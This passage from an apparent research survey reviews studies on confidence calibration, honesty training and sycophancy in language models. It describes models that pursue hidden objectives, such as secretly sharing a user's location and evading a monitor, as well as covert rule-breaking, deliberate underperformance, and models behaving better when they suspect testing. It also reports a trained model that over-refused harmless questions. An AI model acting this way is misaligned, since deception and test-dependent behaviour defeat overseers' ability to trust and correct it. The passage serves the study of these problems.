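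Finlay and colleagues suggest that the model can use the early estimate to rate a question's difficulty from its subject and format, and then use the later estimate to rate the answer itself. The answer had a modest effect on the later estimate. On new subjects, the smaller model's confidence rose by an average of 5.0 percentage points between the two estimates when the answer was right and fell by 3.6 when it was wrong.

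### Predicting confidence before the answer

Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, also looks at confidence before and after answering, but trains predictors on a model's internal activations and leaves the model unchanged. A linear predictor that reads the activations after the answer does better than one that reads them before it. Kale trained a third predictor to predict the later predictor's output from the earlier activations alone. This would let a developer estimate confidence without generating a full answer.

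The method worked on new questions from the same dataset and, to a lesser extent, on new datasets from the same domain. With 500 training examples and five open models, its average ECE was 0.186 on the same dataset, compared with 0.225 for a predictor trained directly on whether the answers were right. On a new dataset in the same domain, the averages were 0.273 and 0.306. Both were less well calibrated there, but the method kept most of its advantage.

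The advantage was no longer consistent across domains, such as from factual recall to maths. Kale concludes that the predictors had not found a universal signal of confidence. A change in difficulty can explain only part of this failure, because Kale chose the questions so that accuracy in every dataset was between 35% and 65%.

The result agrees with the weak transfer of the classifiers in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, since both kinds of predictor assess a model whose weights stay fixed. It does not rule out stated confidence carrying over to new domains. After RLCR training on questions about paragraphs of text, the model's stated confidence separated right from wrong answers in maths better than the untrained model's did. The linear map that Tan and colleagues fitted between a trained model and its base version also carried over to new question sets, but it was fitted to reconstruct the base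 model's activations, not to predict which answers were right.

### When stated confidence collapses onto a few values

A model can't express differences in difficulty if it almost always states the same few numbers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* measured the confidence stated by Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B before any training on confidence. All three stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, and their stated confidence was concentrated on a few high values even when their answers were wrong.

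Reinforcement learning struggles to correct this because it learns only from responses the model actually samples. If the model states the value *cᵢ* with probability *πᵢ*, the update to the log-odds of that value is proportional to

*πᵢ*(*uᵢ* − *J*),

where *uᵢ* is the average reward for stating *cᵢ* and *J* is the average reward over all values. Suppose the model is right 40% of the time on some kind of question, and it states 95% in 99 responses out of 100 and 40% in the other. Stating 40% earns much more, but the update towards it is about 25 times smaller than if the model stated the two values equally often.

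When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise. Throughout training, the model stated few different confidence values for each question. It had learned to shift between a few high values until its average confidence matched its accuracy. Ma and colleagues also found that RLCR pushed the same model's confidence towards extreme values.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* reports a wide spread of confidence, which seems to conflict with these results, but its main model was a base model, not one that had already learned to sound certain. In the same paper, Qwen3-8B trained with RLCR reached an AUROC of only 0.58 on the trained subject, compared with 0.69 for the base model. But its AUROC on new subjects was 0.71, so a weak result on the trained subject does not always mean weak transfer.

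The concentration harms calibration when the difficulty changes. On MinervaMath, a harder maths benchmark than MATH-500, the RLCR-trained Qwen3-8B was right 39.1% less often, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The researchers sample 50 responses to each question and assign each response a confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's own outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). They then select equal numbers of responses at each confidence level. The model trains on the stated confidence in all the selected responses, but on the reasoning only in those with right answers. This is meant to teach it to state lower confidence in wrong answers without teaching it the reasoning that led to them. Across 16 maths and general-reasoning benchmarks, CalibSFT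 improved calibration and discrimination for all five reinforcement-learning methods tested, while accuracy stayed similar.

A model can express its confidence well with only a few different values. Steyvers and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-mini used 81 different confidence values on trivia when its training targets included random noise, but only 12 when they didn't. Its average ECE and AUROC on the training subjects were almost the same either way. Twelve values are enough if they cover the whole range and the model chooses between them according to how likely it is to be right.

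## Does honesty trained in one context hold in others?

To be honest across contexts, a model must give the same answer whether or not it has an incentive to deceive. Training in both honesty and dishonesty has sometimes carried over to settings very unlike the training data. Measuring this requires care, because evasion, disobedience and awareness of being tested can all look like honesty.

### What the MASK score measures

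In Ren and colleagues' MASK benchmark, a model lies when its statement under pressure contradicts the belief it shows under neutral questioning, so an honest mistake is not a lie. The honesty score is the share of items on which the model doesn't lie. That share includes evasive replies and items on which the model has no stable belief, so a model that evaded every question would get a perfect score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.4%, having lied on 26.6% of items, the lowest rate among the ten models listed. But no model was explicitly honest on more than 46% of items, so at least 27 points of that score came from evasion or missing beliefs. Training that raises a model's score may therefore have taught it to evade, which is a single-output behaviour.

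*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of pressure that the benchmark applies. Five push the model to deny a well-known fact, repeat an earlier falsehood, invent statistics, continue a misleading draft or write disinformation. In the sixth, "provided facts", the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) gives the model private information and encourages it to tell the user otherwise. The benchmark skips neutral questioning here because the prompt already contains the fact.

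Ren and colleagues also checked whether a model would admit its lies once the pressure was gone. They asked GPT-4o about its earlier statements in a way meant to take it out of its assigned role, and its answers agreed with the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of cases.

They then tried to make two older models more honest. Adding an instruction to be truthful raised Llama 2 7B's score by 12.2 percentage points and Llama 2 13B's by 8.8. They also trained adapters to move the models' activations towards those that an honesty prompt produces, which raised the scores by 6.6 and 13.1 points respectively. Some of the trained honesty carried over to the benchmark's scenarios, but both models still lied.

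### From admitting mistakes to admitting hidden objectives

The widest transfer of honesty comes from a small dataset about school-level facts. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which the user asks a factual question, the assistant answers, and the user asks whether the answer was true. The assistant answers wrongly in half of the conversations, but it always tells the truth when asked about its answer. Training covered both replies, so the model learned to make mistakes as well as to admit them.

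They tested the model on four much longer tasks, lasting 20 to 150 turns. In one, it books travel for conference guests while following a secret instruction to use only American Airlines, even though other flights are far cheaper. In another, it plans a day trip while secretly sharing the user's location with an outside email address. The system prompt contains the hidden objective and an instruction to keep it confidential. After each task, an interrogator asks the model whether it had such an objective. Control runs have no hidden objective, so a model that always confessed would do badly.

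The main measure is the F1 score, which combines the share of hidden objectives the model admits with the share of its admissions that are true. The trained model averaged 0.98. A model would get that score if, for example, it admitted 97% of its hidden objectives and falsely confessed in 1% of an equal number of control runs. The original GPT-4.1 scored 0 because it never admitted a hidden objective.

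Li and colleagues also divided each objective into three details and counted how many the model revealed in at least five of ten interrogations. The trained model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, and the original model revealed none. In three of the four tasks, giving the model an innocent cover story didn't reduce what it revealed.

Training made the model more honest about its deception when it was interrogated afterwards, but did not make it deceive less. The trained model pursued its hidden objectives as successfully as before and evaded a monitoring model just as often.

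### What the confession training taught

Li and colleagues ran two further experiments that show which parts of the data mattered. In the first, they left the wrong answers in the conversations but trained the model only on the admissions. Detection then fell sharply on two tasks, and the model revealed no details on any task. An instruction to answer falsely, which made the mistakes more like the model's own, partly restored the effect.

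One proposed explanation is that a model trained to give false answers also becomes less willing to admit them. Training GPT-4.1 only to make mistakes reduced the accuracy of its admissions from 99% to 72%. Training it to admit those mistakes then has more to correct, which could produce larger updates and broader transfer. This resembles the explanation of inoculation prompting, in which training changes a model less when it would already have given the target response.

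The second experiment separated belief from truth by using very hard questions on which GPT-4.1 consistently gave the same wrong answer. One version of the data trained the model to call its answer true when it was correct, and the other when it matched what the model believed. Most of the transfer disappeared with the first version, and much of it returned with the second. The transfer therefore depended mainly on the relation between the model's statements and its beliefs, which is what MASK measures.

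The model may also confess because training made it less obedient, since admitting a hidden objective breaks the instruction to keep it secret. After training, the model followed system instructions over conflicting user instructions 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li and colleagues traced this fall to the training on wrong answers, which the transfer also depends on. They think disobedience contributes to the confessions but is unlikely to be the main cause. The experiment on belief supports this view. Both versions of its data contained the same right and wrong answers and differed only in the admissions, so disobedience learned from wrong answers can't explain why one version worked much better.

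The wording of the interrogation also mattered. Multiple-choice questions worked better than open ones as a starting point, and questions about whether the model had done harm worked worst. Li and colleagues warn that an instruction to keep a secret may be a weaker incentive than a goal the model acquired in training. A model might also be unable to describe such a goal, even if it is honest.

A developer can instead leave the working model unchanged and use a confession-trained copy only to answer questions about the working model's transcripts. This method detected hidden objectives almost as well, but it revealed fewer details and was no longer resistant to cover stories.

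### Confessions and covert actions at OpenAI

*Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (OpenAI, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train GPT-5 Thinking to write a separate report after each answer on whether it had followed its instructions. The reward for the report depended only on its honesty, and admitting a fault did not lower the reward for the answer. In situations unlike the training data, the model often confessed to faults it had hidden in its answer, though training improved this only modestly.

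OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, also trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately doing badly on a test. According to *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4% across 26 held-out evaluations.

The researchers could not rule out that awareness of being tested explains part of that improvement. The models often mentioned in their reasoning that they might be under evaluation, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert actions while its absence increased them. The low rate may therefore not hold when a model believes it is in real use. A grader can spot a covert action in one transcript, but detecting dependence on test awareness requires comparing transcripts with and without signs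 of a test.

### Dishonesty that spreads

Training on data that contain no pressure to lie can also make a model dishonest. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended earlier work on emergent misalignment to honesty. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on insecure code, wrong maths solutions or wrong medical advice, and used three parts of MASK to compare the resulting models with ones trained on normal versions of the same data.

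Training on wrong maths solutions lowered honesty on provided facts from 56.9% to 34.3%, and training on wrong medical advice lowered it from 55.1% to 38.0%. In the disinformation scenarios, training on insecure code lowered honesty from 71.2% to 36.8%, but training on wrong maths solutions raised it.

Training on bad answers weakened a relational property, even though a grader can judge each of those answers on its own. It is less clear that the models learned to contradict their beliefs. They may instead have become more likely to say false things in any setting. That would also lower their scores on provided facts, where the benchmark does not check whether a model gives the same false answer under neutral conditions.

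In a second experiment, Hu and colleagues mixed small amounts of wrong medical advice into ordinary instruction data. When the wrong advice made up 1% of the data, it lowered Qwen2.5 7B's honesty on provided facts by 25% relative to the original model, and by over 30% relative to a model trained only on the clean data. The same share lowered Llama's honesty by 8%. Scores on general ability tests did not systematically decline, so those tests would not have revealed the problem.

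Results on a second benchmark, DeceptionBench, are weaker. It counts a response as deceptive if the model's reasoning agrees with its belief but its final output contradicts that belief. Training Llama on severely wrong medical advice gave a deception rate of 34.5%, compared with 22.2% after training on correct advice. But with the mixed data, Llama's rate did not rise steadily with the share of bad examples. It was 25.7% with none, 21.1% with 5%, 30.6% with 30% and 26.7% with 50%. Qwen's rate rose from 18.9% to 22.8% with 2% bad examples. The published percentages fit a test of about 180 items, so Qwen's rise is about seven extra deceptive responses and could be chance.

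Feedback from users may have a similar effect. Hu and colleagues simulated conversations between Llama and people seeking therapy, some of whom held biased views, and trained the model on the conversations these users rated highly. When 5% of the users were biased, honesty on provided facts fell from 47.8% to 44.9% under supervised fine-tuning, and from 48.0% to 41.4% under a method that also used the low-rated conversations as negative examples. Other language models played all the users, so the result may not hold for real people.

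### Removing deception without removing context

A developer can also train directly on cases in which a model has deceived. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, collected questions that a model answered correctly in a neutral setting but falsely under pressure. In most cases, the system prompt made agreeing with the user the assistant's goal, and the user had a wrong belief. A smaller share of cases came from MASK. Tang and Khanna used two reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, QwQ and a version of Qwen (R1 below) trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

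Their first method works like BCT, with the model's neutral answer and reasoning as the target. It nearly eliminated deception on new questions under the same kind of pressure, but it also made the models ignore much of the system prompt, including legitimate instructions.

Tang and Khanna call this "context blindness" and propose PACT to avoid it. PACT keeps the neutral answer and reasoning but adds a short opening in which the model notes the pressure and decides not to let it change the answer. Half of the training steps use ordinary system-prompt tasks, such as keeping a secret or following a format, with the original model's responses as targets.

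| Model and training | Deceptive answers | Secrets kept, of 30 | System instructions followed | Reasoning mentions the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ, untrained | 66.6% | 27 | 94.2% | 99.8% |
| QwQ, copying neutral responses | 0.7% | 2 | 74.8% | 34% |
| QwQ, PACT | 1.0% | 28 | 93.6% | 99.4% |
| R1, untrained | 50.4% | 28 | 82.4% | 91.1% |
| R1, copying neutral responses | 2.5% | 2 | 54.8% | 14% |
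| R1, PACT | 2.5% | 25 | 81.4% | 97.8% |

In the secret-keeping test, the model might have to help with a surprise party without giving it away. After copying neutral responses, the models often answered like outsiders and revealed the surprise. Results on maths and general knowledge tests barely changed, because those tests have no system prompt.

Both parts of PACT were necessary. With the added opening alone, the models' reasoning mentioned the user again, but QwQ kept only 9 secrets and R1 only 6. With the ordinary tasks alone, the models kept most secrets, but their reasoning still seldom mentioned the user.

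A method that only makes the recorded deceptive answers less likely was less reliable. It left R1 deceptive on 25% of questions. It lowered QwQ's rate to 2.5%, but many of QwQ's replies kept the flattering tone and dropped only the false claim.

### How far the removal carried

Tang and Khanna tested transfer using the models trained to copy neutral responses, so these results don't directly show how well PACT transfers. When no system prompt asked for agreement, the rate of giving in to users who were wrong fell from 8.8% to 0% in QwQ and from 16.9% to 3.9% in R1. When the user kept pushing back over three turns, the rate fell from 76.6% to 3.0% in QwQ and from 53.8% to 10.2% in R1.

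Lying under other kinds of pressure fell less. On 300 new MASK items, where the model plays a role that gives it a reason to lie about a fact, the rate fell from 44% to 21% in one model and from 35% to 18% in the other. Between 13% and 18% of the training examples came from MASK, so both models had already trained on similar situations. Training mostly on resisting sycophancy thus almost eliminated sycophancy and about halved these other lies.

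PACT did not clearly make the models better judges of a user's suggestion. Before training, QwQ accepted 82% of correct suggestions and 58% of false ones on questions it could not answer correctly by itself. After training, it accepted 30% and 4%, so the gap between the two rates only grew from 24 to 26 percentage points. For R1, the gap shrank from 36 points to 23. Tang and Khanna consider it acceptable for the models to reject more suggestions on such questions, since a model with no belief of its own does not have to defer to the user.

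The change was also easy to reverse. Ten fine-tuning steps on deceptive answers to ten unseen questions raised PACT's deception rate on further questions from 2.9% to 71.8% in QwQ and from 6.8% to 77.7% in R1. Fine-tuning for 100 steps on honest answers to related questions did not bring deception back in the models tested. The models' activations still reflected the pressure after training, and the main change was in late layers. The training seems to have changed how the models respond to the pressure without removing the mechanism that produces deception.

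### One internal signal of truth, or several?

Honesty training might generalize to more contexts if a model uses the same internal signal for every kind of falsehood. Researchers look for such a signal with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. Training a probe on one kind of falsehood and testing it on another shows how similarly the model represents the two.

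Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on five types of statements: those true or false by definition, by logic, as facts about the world, within a work of fiction, or by ethical standards. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on each type worked well on the others and on some earlier tests of deception, but did little better than chance on sycophantic lying (AUROC of about 0.55).

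To collect examples of sycophantic lying, the researchers recorded the model's answers to science and maths questions, then added a user who claimed expertise and preferred a particular answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie, and used cases where the model kept its original answer for comparison.

Ying and colleagues also trained a probe on all the data together, and it worked well on every kind of falsehood, including sycophantic lying. The model therefore has directions in its activations that separate truth from falsehood across all these kinds, though a probe trained on only one kind may not find them. After removing the shared directions, they found others that worked for only one kind. They conclude that the model has general signals, signals shared by some kinds of falsehood, and signals specific to one kind.

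To predict which probes would transfer, they compared the probe directions *a* and *b* using

*a*ᵀΣ*b* / √((*a*ᵀΣ*a*)(*b*ᵀΣ*b*)),

where Σ is the covariance of the activations in the test data. This explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. The formula is the correlation between the scores that the two probes give to the same test examples. It is therefore a good predictor almost by construction, because a probe whose scores closely track those of a successful probe should also succeed.

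Probes can show that a signal exists without showing that the model uses it. Shifting Llama 3.1 8B's activations along most of the specific directions slightly increased its preference for correct answers to factual questions, while shifting them along the general direction slightly reduced that preference. A general direction may therefore be useful for detecting lies but poor for making a model more honest.

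Post-training appears to make models represent sycophantic lying less like other falsehoods. Probes trained on four of the truth types detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of Llama 70B, but only 0.62 in the chat version. Ying and colleagues suggest that this separation may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but they did not test whether it causes the sycophancy.

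### A circuit that sycophancy and lying share

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion by looking at attention heads. For each of twelve open models, Pandey ranked the heads by how differently they behave when a user's stated answer is wrong rather than right. Pandey then ranked them by how differently they behave on false statements than on true ones, using different facts and no user opinion.

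The two rankings largely shared the same top heads. In Gemma 2 2B, 13 of the top 15 heads were the same, compared with about one expected by chance. Across the twelve models, the overlap ranged from 40% to 87%. In the two models where Pandey traced the connections between heads, the two tasks also used nearly the same connections. But when Pandey instead ranked heads by their causal effect on the answer, only 3 of the top 15 were the same in Llama 3.1 8B.

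Switching off the 13 shared heads in Gemma raised sycophancy from 28% to 81% but barely changed its accuracy at judging isolated facts (69% before, 70% after). These heads evidently help Gemma avoid agreeing with users who are wrong. Switching off the shared heads in Qwen3 8B had the opposite effect, reducing sycophancy by 61 percentage points.

Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B have the same base weights but different post-training. Sycophancy fell from 39% in the first to 3.5% in the second, but the number of shared heads among the top 72 fell only from 57 to 51.

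Pandey also used DPO to train two smaller models against sycophancy, on 1,000 pairs split equally between right and wrong user opinions. Sycophancy fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral 7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma 2 2B. A probe trained on sycophancy prompts still worked about as well on false statements, with its AUROC going from 0.844 to 0.836 in Mistral and from 0.674 to 0.648 in Gemma. This shows that an internal signal persisted after training, much like the cue-carrying circuit that survived consistency training. Pandey did not report whether the trained models also lied less in other settings.

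### Where the two studies conflict

The studies disagree about whether probes transfer between sycophancy and other falsehoods in chat models. Ying and colleagues report poor transfer in both directions. Pandey reports that probes trained on sycophancy detected false statements with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models, though only 0.61 in a fourth. But the two studies use "sycophancy" for different comparisons.

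| | Ying and colleagues | Pandey |
|---|---|---|
| What the sycophancy probe separates | Answers the model changed to suit the user from answers it kept | Prompts with a wrong user from prompts with a right one |
| Where it reads activations | Across the model's answer | At the end of the prompt, before the answer |
| Models probed | Llama and Qwen2.5, 3 to 70 billion parameters | Gemma 2, Mistral, Qwen3 and Qwen2.5, 1.5 to 8 billion |
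| Effect of training | Base models compared with chat models | The same model before and after anti-sycophancy DPO |

Pandey's probe detects that the user is wrong, whether or not the model goes on to agree, while the probe of Ying and colleagues detects that the model has given up its own answer. Both sets of results could be correct if a model represents a user's false claim much like any other false statement but represents its own decision to agree quite differently. The claim in Pandey's title would need stronger evidence, from a probe tested only on prompts where the model went on to agree.

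Pandey offers another explanation, that full probes pick up features specific to one task while simpler average differences isolate the shared part. But the paper describes the successful probe as a logistic regression on the residual stream, the same kind that Ying and colleagues used, so the type of probe can't explain the difference.

Two tasks can also share heads but use separate directions, because one head can write different information for different tasks. When users stated opinions on matters of taste, such as pineapple on pizza, Pandey found many of the same heads at work, but they wrote in a direction almost unrelated to the one for factual correctness. The directions for sycophancy about facts and for false statements were partly aligned, with average cosine similarities of 0.43 to 0.81 for the most important heads.

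The findings about training are also compatible. Post-training could separate sycophantic lying from other falsehoods when it turns a base model into a chat model, and later anti-sycophancy training could leave that separation unchanged. Researchers could settle the remaining disagreement by running both kinds of probe on the same chat models and checking whether training against sycophancy reduces lying most in the models where the two signals are closest.

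## What makes a trained relation last?

Ten steps of fine-tuning on deceptive answers undid Tang and Khanna's honesty training. Deliberate attempts to reverse a model's training are rare, but most models face harder tests, longer conversations and later training for unrelated purposes. The best evidence is on harder tests, where researchers have compared two sources of training text.

### Recorded answers and fresh answers

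BCT trains a model on recorded answers that it generated earlier, while OPCT corrects answers that the current model generates in response to the cued prompt. Han and colleagues compared OPCT with ordinary fine-tuning on recorded answers in three tasks (sycophancy, jailbreaks and safety warnings), using three models per task and the same prompts for both methods.

For sycophancy, they trained on 14,222 pairs of multiple-choice prompts and tested on 2,000 new questions. The models chose the user's wrong suggestion 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after BCT and 8.1% after OPCT. To exclude ordinary mistakes, the table shows only how many percentage points more often the models chose that option when the user suggested it.

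| Model | Untrained | BCT | OPCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 10.3 | 6.6 | 2.5 |
| Nemotron 30B | 13.3 | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.6 | 3.3 | 1.2 |

On average, BCT removed 43% of the suggestion's effect and OPCT removed 75%.

Recorded answers may leave out the kind of failure seen in one response from the BCT-trained Qwen model. The model was asked which factor raises the risk of lung cancer, in a prompt that also said a leading expert favoured saturated fat. It recalled the relevant study, identified beta-carotene supplements as the right answer, and then chose saturated fat because the expert had. Responses like this one can appear in OPCT's training but not in BCT's.

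The comparison is not quite even, though, because BCT learned from one recorded answer per prompt, while OPCT learned from four fresh ones and made about four times as many updates. The test suggestions resembled those in training and were always wrong, so the experiment doesn't show transfer to new kinds of cue or an ability to distinguish right suggestions from wrong ones.

On jailbreaks, the two methods looked equally good until the test became harder. Against a fixed set of disguised requests, both reduced successful attacks from about 35% to 4% or less. Against attacks adapted to each model, the results section reports average success rates of 97% before training, 5% after BCT and almost zero after OPCT. A table in the appendix implies about 10% for BCT. (The paper's introduction says that such attacks broke 87% of cases under BCT, but its abstract gives 87% as the share that BCT defended.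 Only the abstract's version is close to the results.)

BCT also did more damage to general ability. In the worst case, BCT against jailbreaks lowered GPT-OSS-20B from 90.6% to 6.8% on MATH-500, a much larger drop than the 28 points mentioned in the abstract. The model's perfect record against the adapted attacks may therefore partly reflect an inability to give usable answers. OPCT kept the same model at 88.4%, but it lowered Qwen3-8B from 80.8% to 59.2%, nearly as far as BCT did (57.4%). BCT's learning rate in the jailbreak runs was ten times OPCT's, which could account for some of the difference in damage.

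### Is the advantage special to relations?

Han and colleagues' third task is closer to a single-output behaviour, because a reader can tell from one response whether the model warned the user about a hazard. They used SAGE-Eval, a test in which ordinary requests touch on a safety fact without mentioning it. Training covered 54 facts about medicines, older people, chemicals and computer security, and testing covered 50 facts about animals, children and the outdoors.

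OPCT did better than ordinary fine-tuning on two of the three models and equally well on the third. For two of the models, OPCT used one response per prompt while ordinary fine-tuning used three, so it did better with less text on at least one model. But OPCT's learning rate on those two models was ten times higher, so ordinary fine-tuning may have changed them less. The test also counts a refusal as a pass. After OPCT, Llama 3.1 8B refused harmless questions more often, and its score on a companion test of such questions fell from 0.89 to 0.81.

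Fresh text therefore seems to help with both safety warnings and sycophancy, and research on ordinary skills suggests a similar pattern. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained models on an arithmetic card game and a navigation task, then changed the rules or the visual setting. Skills learned through reinforcement learning carried over to the changed tasks, while supervised fine-tuning mostly taught the models the training rules. Supervised fine-tuning was still useful as a first stage because it stabilised the models' output format.

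In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5 3B on maths, science questions or tool use, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks to see what it had forgotten. Reinforcement learning hardly changed its scores on those benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar performance on the new task, but the model lost much more of what it could do before.

The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the trained and original models on the new task. Suppose a question has two right answers, and the original model gives the first 40% of the time, the second 10% of the time, and a wrong answer the rest of the time. Of the models that are always right, the one closest to the original gives the two answers 80% and 20% of the time, and its divergence is ln 2, or about 0.7. Fine-tuning on data that contain only the second answer moves the model towards giving that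 answer every time, where the divergence is ln 10, or about 2.3. Reinforcement learning tends towards the 80/20 split because it strengthens answers the model already gives.

This explanation attributes forgetting to the training text rather than the algorithm, and two further experiments support it. In a small image-labelling task, Shenfeld and colleagues found the correct answers closest to the original model's own, and supervised fine-tuning on them caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of a model already trained by reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning. KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models, compared with 96% in the image task, so other factors may matter too.

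Later work disputes the claim that supervised fine-tuning generalizes worse. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning can match or beat reinforcement learning with suitable data. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that the usual comparison is uneven, because reinforcement learning uses eight responses to each problem and supervised fine-tuning uses one. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths and tested it on twelve other reasoning tasks. Reinforcement learning raised its average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8, and supervised fine-tuning on one correct response per problem did worse.

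When Hou and colleagues matched supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the number of responses, at about 138,000, the two generalized about equally well. Supervised fine-tuning did better when 90% of its responses came from the model trained by reinforcement learning and 10% from a larger model. Hou and colleagues attribute the benefit of more data to rare solution methods, which a small dataset seldom includes. Since most of the best-performing data came from a model already trained by reinforcement learning, the result doesn't show that developers can skip that stage.

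Han and colleagues' sycophancy experiment has the same kind of imbalance, with four responses per question for OPCT and one for BCT. A fairer comparison would give BCT four different recorded answers to each question, which would show how much of OPCT's advantage comes from fresh text and how much from more text.

In another sycophancy experiment, fresh text had no clear advantage. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) trained SmolLM3-3B on true-or-false questions with a user's opinion attached. Before training, the opinion changed the model's answer on about a quarter of the test questions. Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers reduced this to 1% under the system prompt used in training and 2% under a different one. Reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers reduced it to 2% and 5%, and used about 60 times as much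 compute. The test had only 100 questions and each method had one training run, so these small differences could be noise.

A third method, which adjusted only 32 attention heads, did well under its training prompt (3%) but poorly under the other (19%), where the model's accuracy also fell by at least 12 points. Which parts of the model a developer adjusts can evidently matter as much as the source of the text.

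### Longer conversations

All of these tests apply pressure once. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) introduced two measures of resistance over five turns. Turn of Flip is the turn at which a model first abandons its position, and Number of Flips is how often it changes sides.

An average Turn of Flip can't distinguish a model that starts better from one that holds out longer. Suppose each conversation has five turns, and we count the turns a model spends on the right side before its first lapse. A model that starts on the right side for 60% of questions and never gives in averages three turns, and so does a model that always starts on the right side and gives in on the fourth turn.

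*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 25 turns. A second model plays a confident but mistaken user and writes a new challenge to each reply. The table covers 100 questions that each contain a false assumption. The last three columns give the percentage of questions on which the tested model had endorsed the assumption by the turn shown, including questions it got wrong at the start.

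| Model | Wrong at the start | By turn 5 | By turn 10 | By turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 51% | 93% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8% | 50% | 76% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 42% | 62% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2% | 25% | 45% | 65% |

How well a model resisted in the early turns poorly predicted how well it would hold out later. Gemini and DeepSeek were level after five turns but 17 points apart after ten. GPT-5.6 Terra still held the right position on 75 questions after five turns, but had abandoned it on 40 of those by turn 25. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged the replies, including its own, which may have favoured it.

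In 50% to 89% of the collapses that Tang and colleagues analysed in models with readable reasoning, the model gave in while its reasoning still contained the right answer. The BCT-trained Qwen model did the same in the lung cancer example.

These are finished models, so the results can't show what any particular training contributed. Tang and colleagues also tested two versions of OLMo 3 7B that share a base model, one instruction-tuned and one trained to reason at length. The reasoning training did not make the model more steadfast in this comparison. The instruction-tuned and reasoning versions were almost equal on false assumptions (90% and 88%), but the reasoning version gave in more often on questions built around stereotypes (62% against 44%).

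Mytsyk and colleagues compare a model before and after training against sycophancy. Their main method uses the Bayesian Truth Serum, a reward that needs no answer key. The model writes 64 responses to a prompt, each with an answer and a prediction of how common that answer will be. The first term of the reward is the logarithm of the answer's actual share divided by its predicted share, and the second term rewards accurate predictions. If 60% of the responses say "false" when the group predicted 45%, the first term is ln(0.60/0.45), or about 0.29, for "false" and about −0.32 for "true". As in RMCT, each response's score depends on the other responses.

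Five small models were trained on conversations of up to five turns and tested on new ones. The average number of turns before the first flip rose in every model, by 0.18 to 1.04 turns, and the rise was statistically significant in three.

The gains are hard to interpret because a model that always gives the same answer would get a perfect score on two of the three kinds of conversation. In the third kind, where the right option varies at random, such a model would average about 2.5 turns. Phi-3, which improved most overall, reached 2.96, but it could have done that by starting with the right answer more often. SmolLM3 also became less steadfast on some items. Before training, it defended a ban on a tobacco product for all five turns. After training, it dropped the position at the first challenge, although it had just concluded in its reasoning that the ban was justified.

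A model may also hold out longer because it starts with more confidence. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) distinguishes how firmly a model holds an answer from how far a user's claim moves it, and finds that post-training changes the first much more than the second. Suppose each challenge lowers the log-odds of the right answer by 1. A model that starts 90% sure falls below even odds at the third challenge, while one that starts 99% sure lasts until the fifth, even though each challenge moves both models equally far.

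The same distinction may explain part of a disagreement about where sycophancy comes from. *Don't Blame The Preferences* finds that it is usually well established by the end of supervised fine-tuning, whereas Blank and colleagues found that it nearly tripled during DPO. If DPO mostly made the model's answers less stable, the model could change them more often without users' claims having any more influence than before.

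The clearest improvement over many turns is in a single-output behaviour, distress, which BCT reduced in the 20-turn test by Gautam and colleagues. They took the training prompts from conversations in which users had repeatedly rejected the model's answers, so the training histories resembled those in the test. *TurnWise* (2026) finds that skill in long conversations is distinct from skill in single exchanges and improves with training on synthetic conversations. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains on the relation itself, with a reward based on whether a simulated user contradicts its assigned background or earlier statements.

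A trained relation that lasts longer is not always better. *FIGS* (2026) criticises the five-turn benchmark of Hong and colleagues because its simulated users never give the model a good reason to change its position. The user in the 25-turn test is also always wrong, so a model trained to do well on these tests could become stubborn without scoring lower.

### Later training on something else

Showing that later training erodes a relation requires a control, because the same training may also change a model that never learned the relation. Gupta, Zhang and Jin included such a control and found no clear relapse on the trained cue beyond the rise in the control models. Most other evidence comes from properties that models already had, measured before and after fine-tuning.

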